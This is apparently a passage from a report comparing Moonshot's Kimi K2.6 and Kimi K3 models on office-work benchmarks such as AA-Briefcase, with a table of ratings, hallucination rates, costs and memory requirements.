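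The largest change was Moonshot's own release of Kimi K3 in July. In the launch post on Kimi's website, Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had been less open about where K2.6 trailed its competitors.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) compares Kimi K2.6 and K3 on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work in which models search large collections of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations or designs. The rating combines correctness, quality of analysis and presentation. K2.6 scored 816 and K3 scored 1543. Claude Opus 4.8, released five weeks after K2.6, scored 1347.

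These gaps are large. If the ratings work as in chess, Opus 4.8's work would beat K2.6's about 95% of the time. These results don't include AA-Briefcase scores for the closed models in Moonshot's table, so they can't show how far K2.6 was behind those models in April. But K2.6 did badly on this private test, and it also came last on APEX-Agents, the other test that sets professional tasks within large collections of files. Two poor results on such similar work are unlikely to be just bad luck.

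K3 is better than K2.6 at most things, but not all. The knowledge and price figures below are from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Measurement | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase rating | 816 | 1543 |
| GDPval-AA rating, second version | 1190 | 1668 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 33% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | 39% | 51% |
| Price per million output tokens | $4 | $15 |
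| Output tokens per AA-Briefcase task | 42,000 | 120,000 |
| Cost per AA-Briefcase task | about $1 | $10.57 |

K3 answers more questions correctly than K2.6, but when it lacks the answer, it is more likely to make one up. It also costs about ten times as much per office task and takes almost an hour on each.

By autumn, Moonshot had another newer model, K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K2.6 on the Japanese finance test. Two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on the index in September, according to Artificial Analysis. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on a new version of the index built mostly from private tests.

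Artificial Analysis now labels K2.6 "deprecated" and suggests K3 instead. That is sensible advice for someone who pays by the token and needs the better results, but it is harder for a company that runs K2.6 on its own servers to follow, because K3 would need nearly three times as much memory (about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter).
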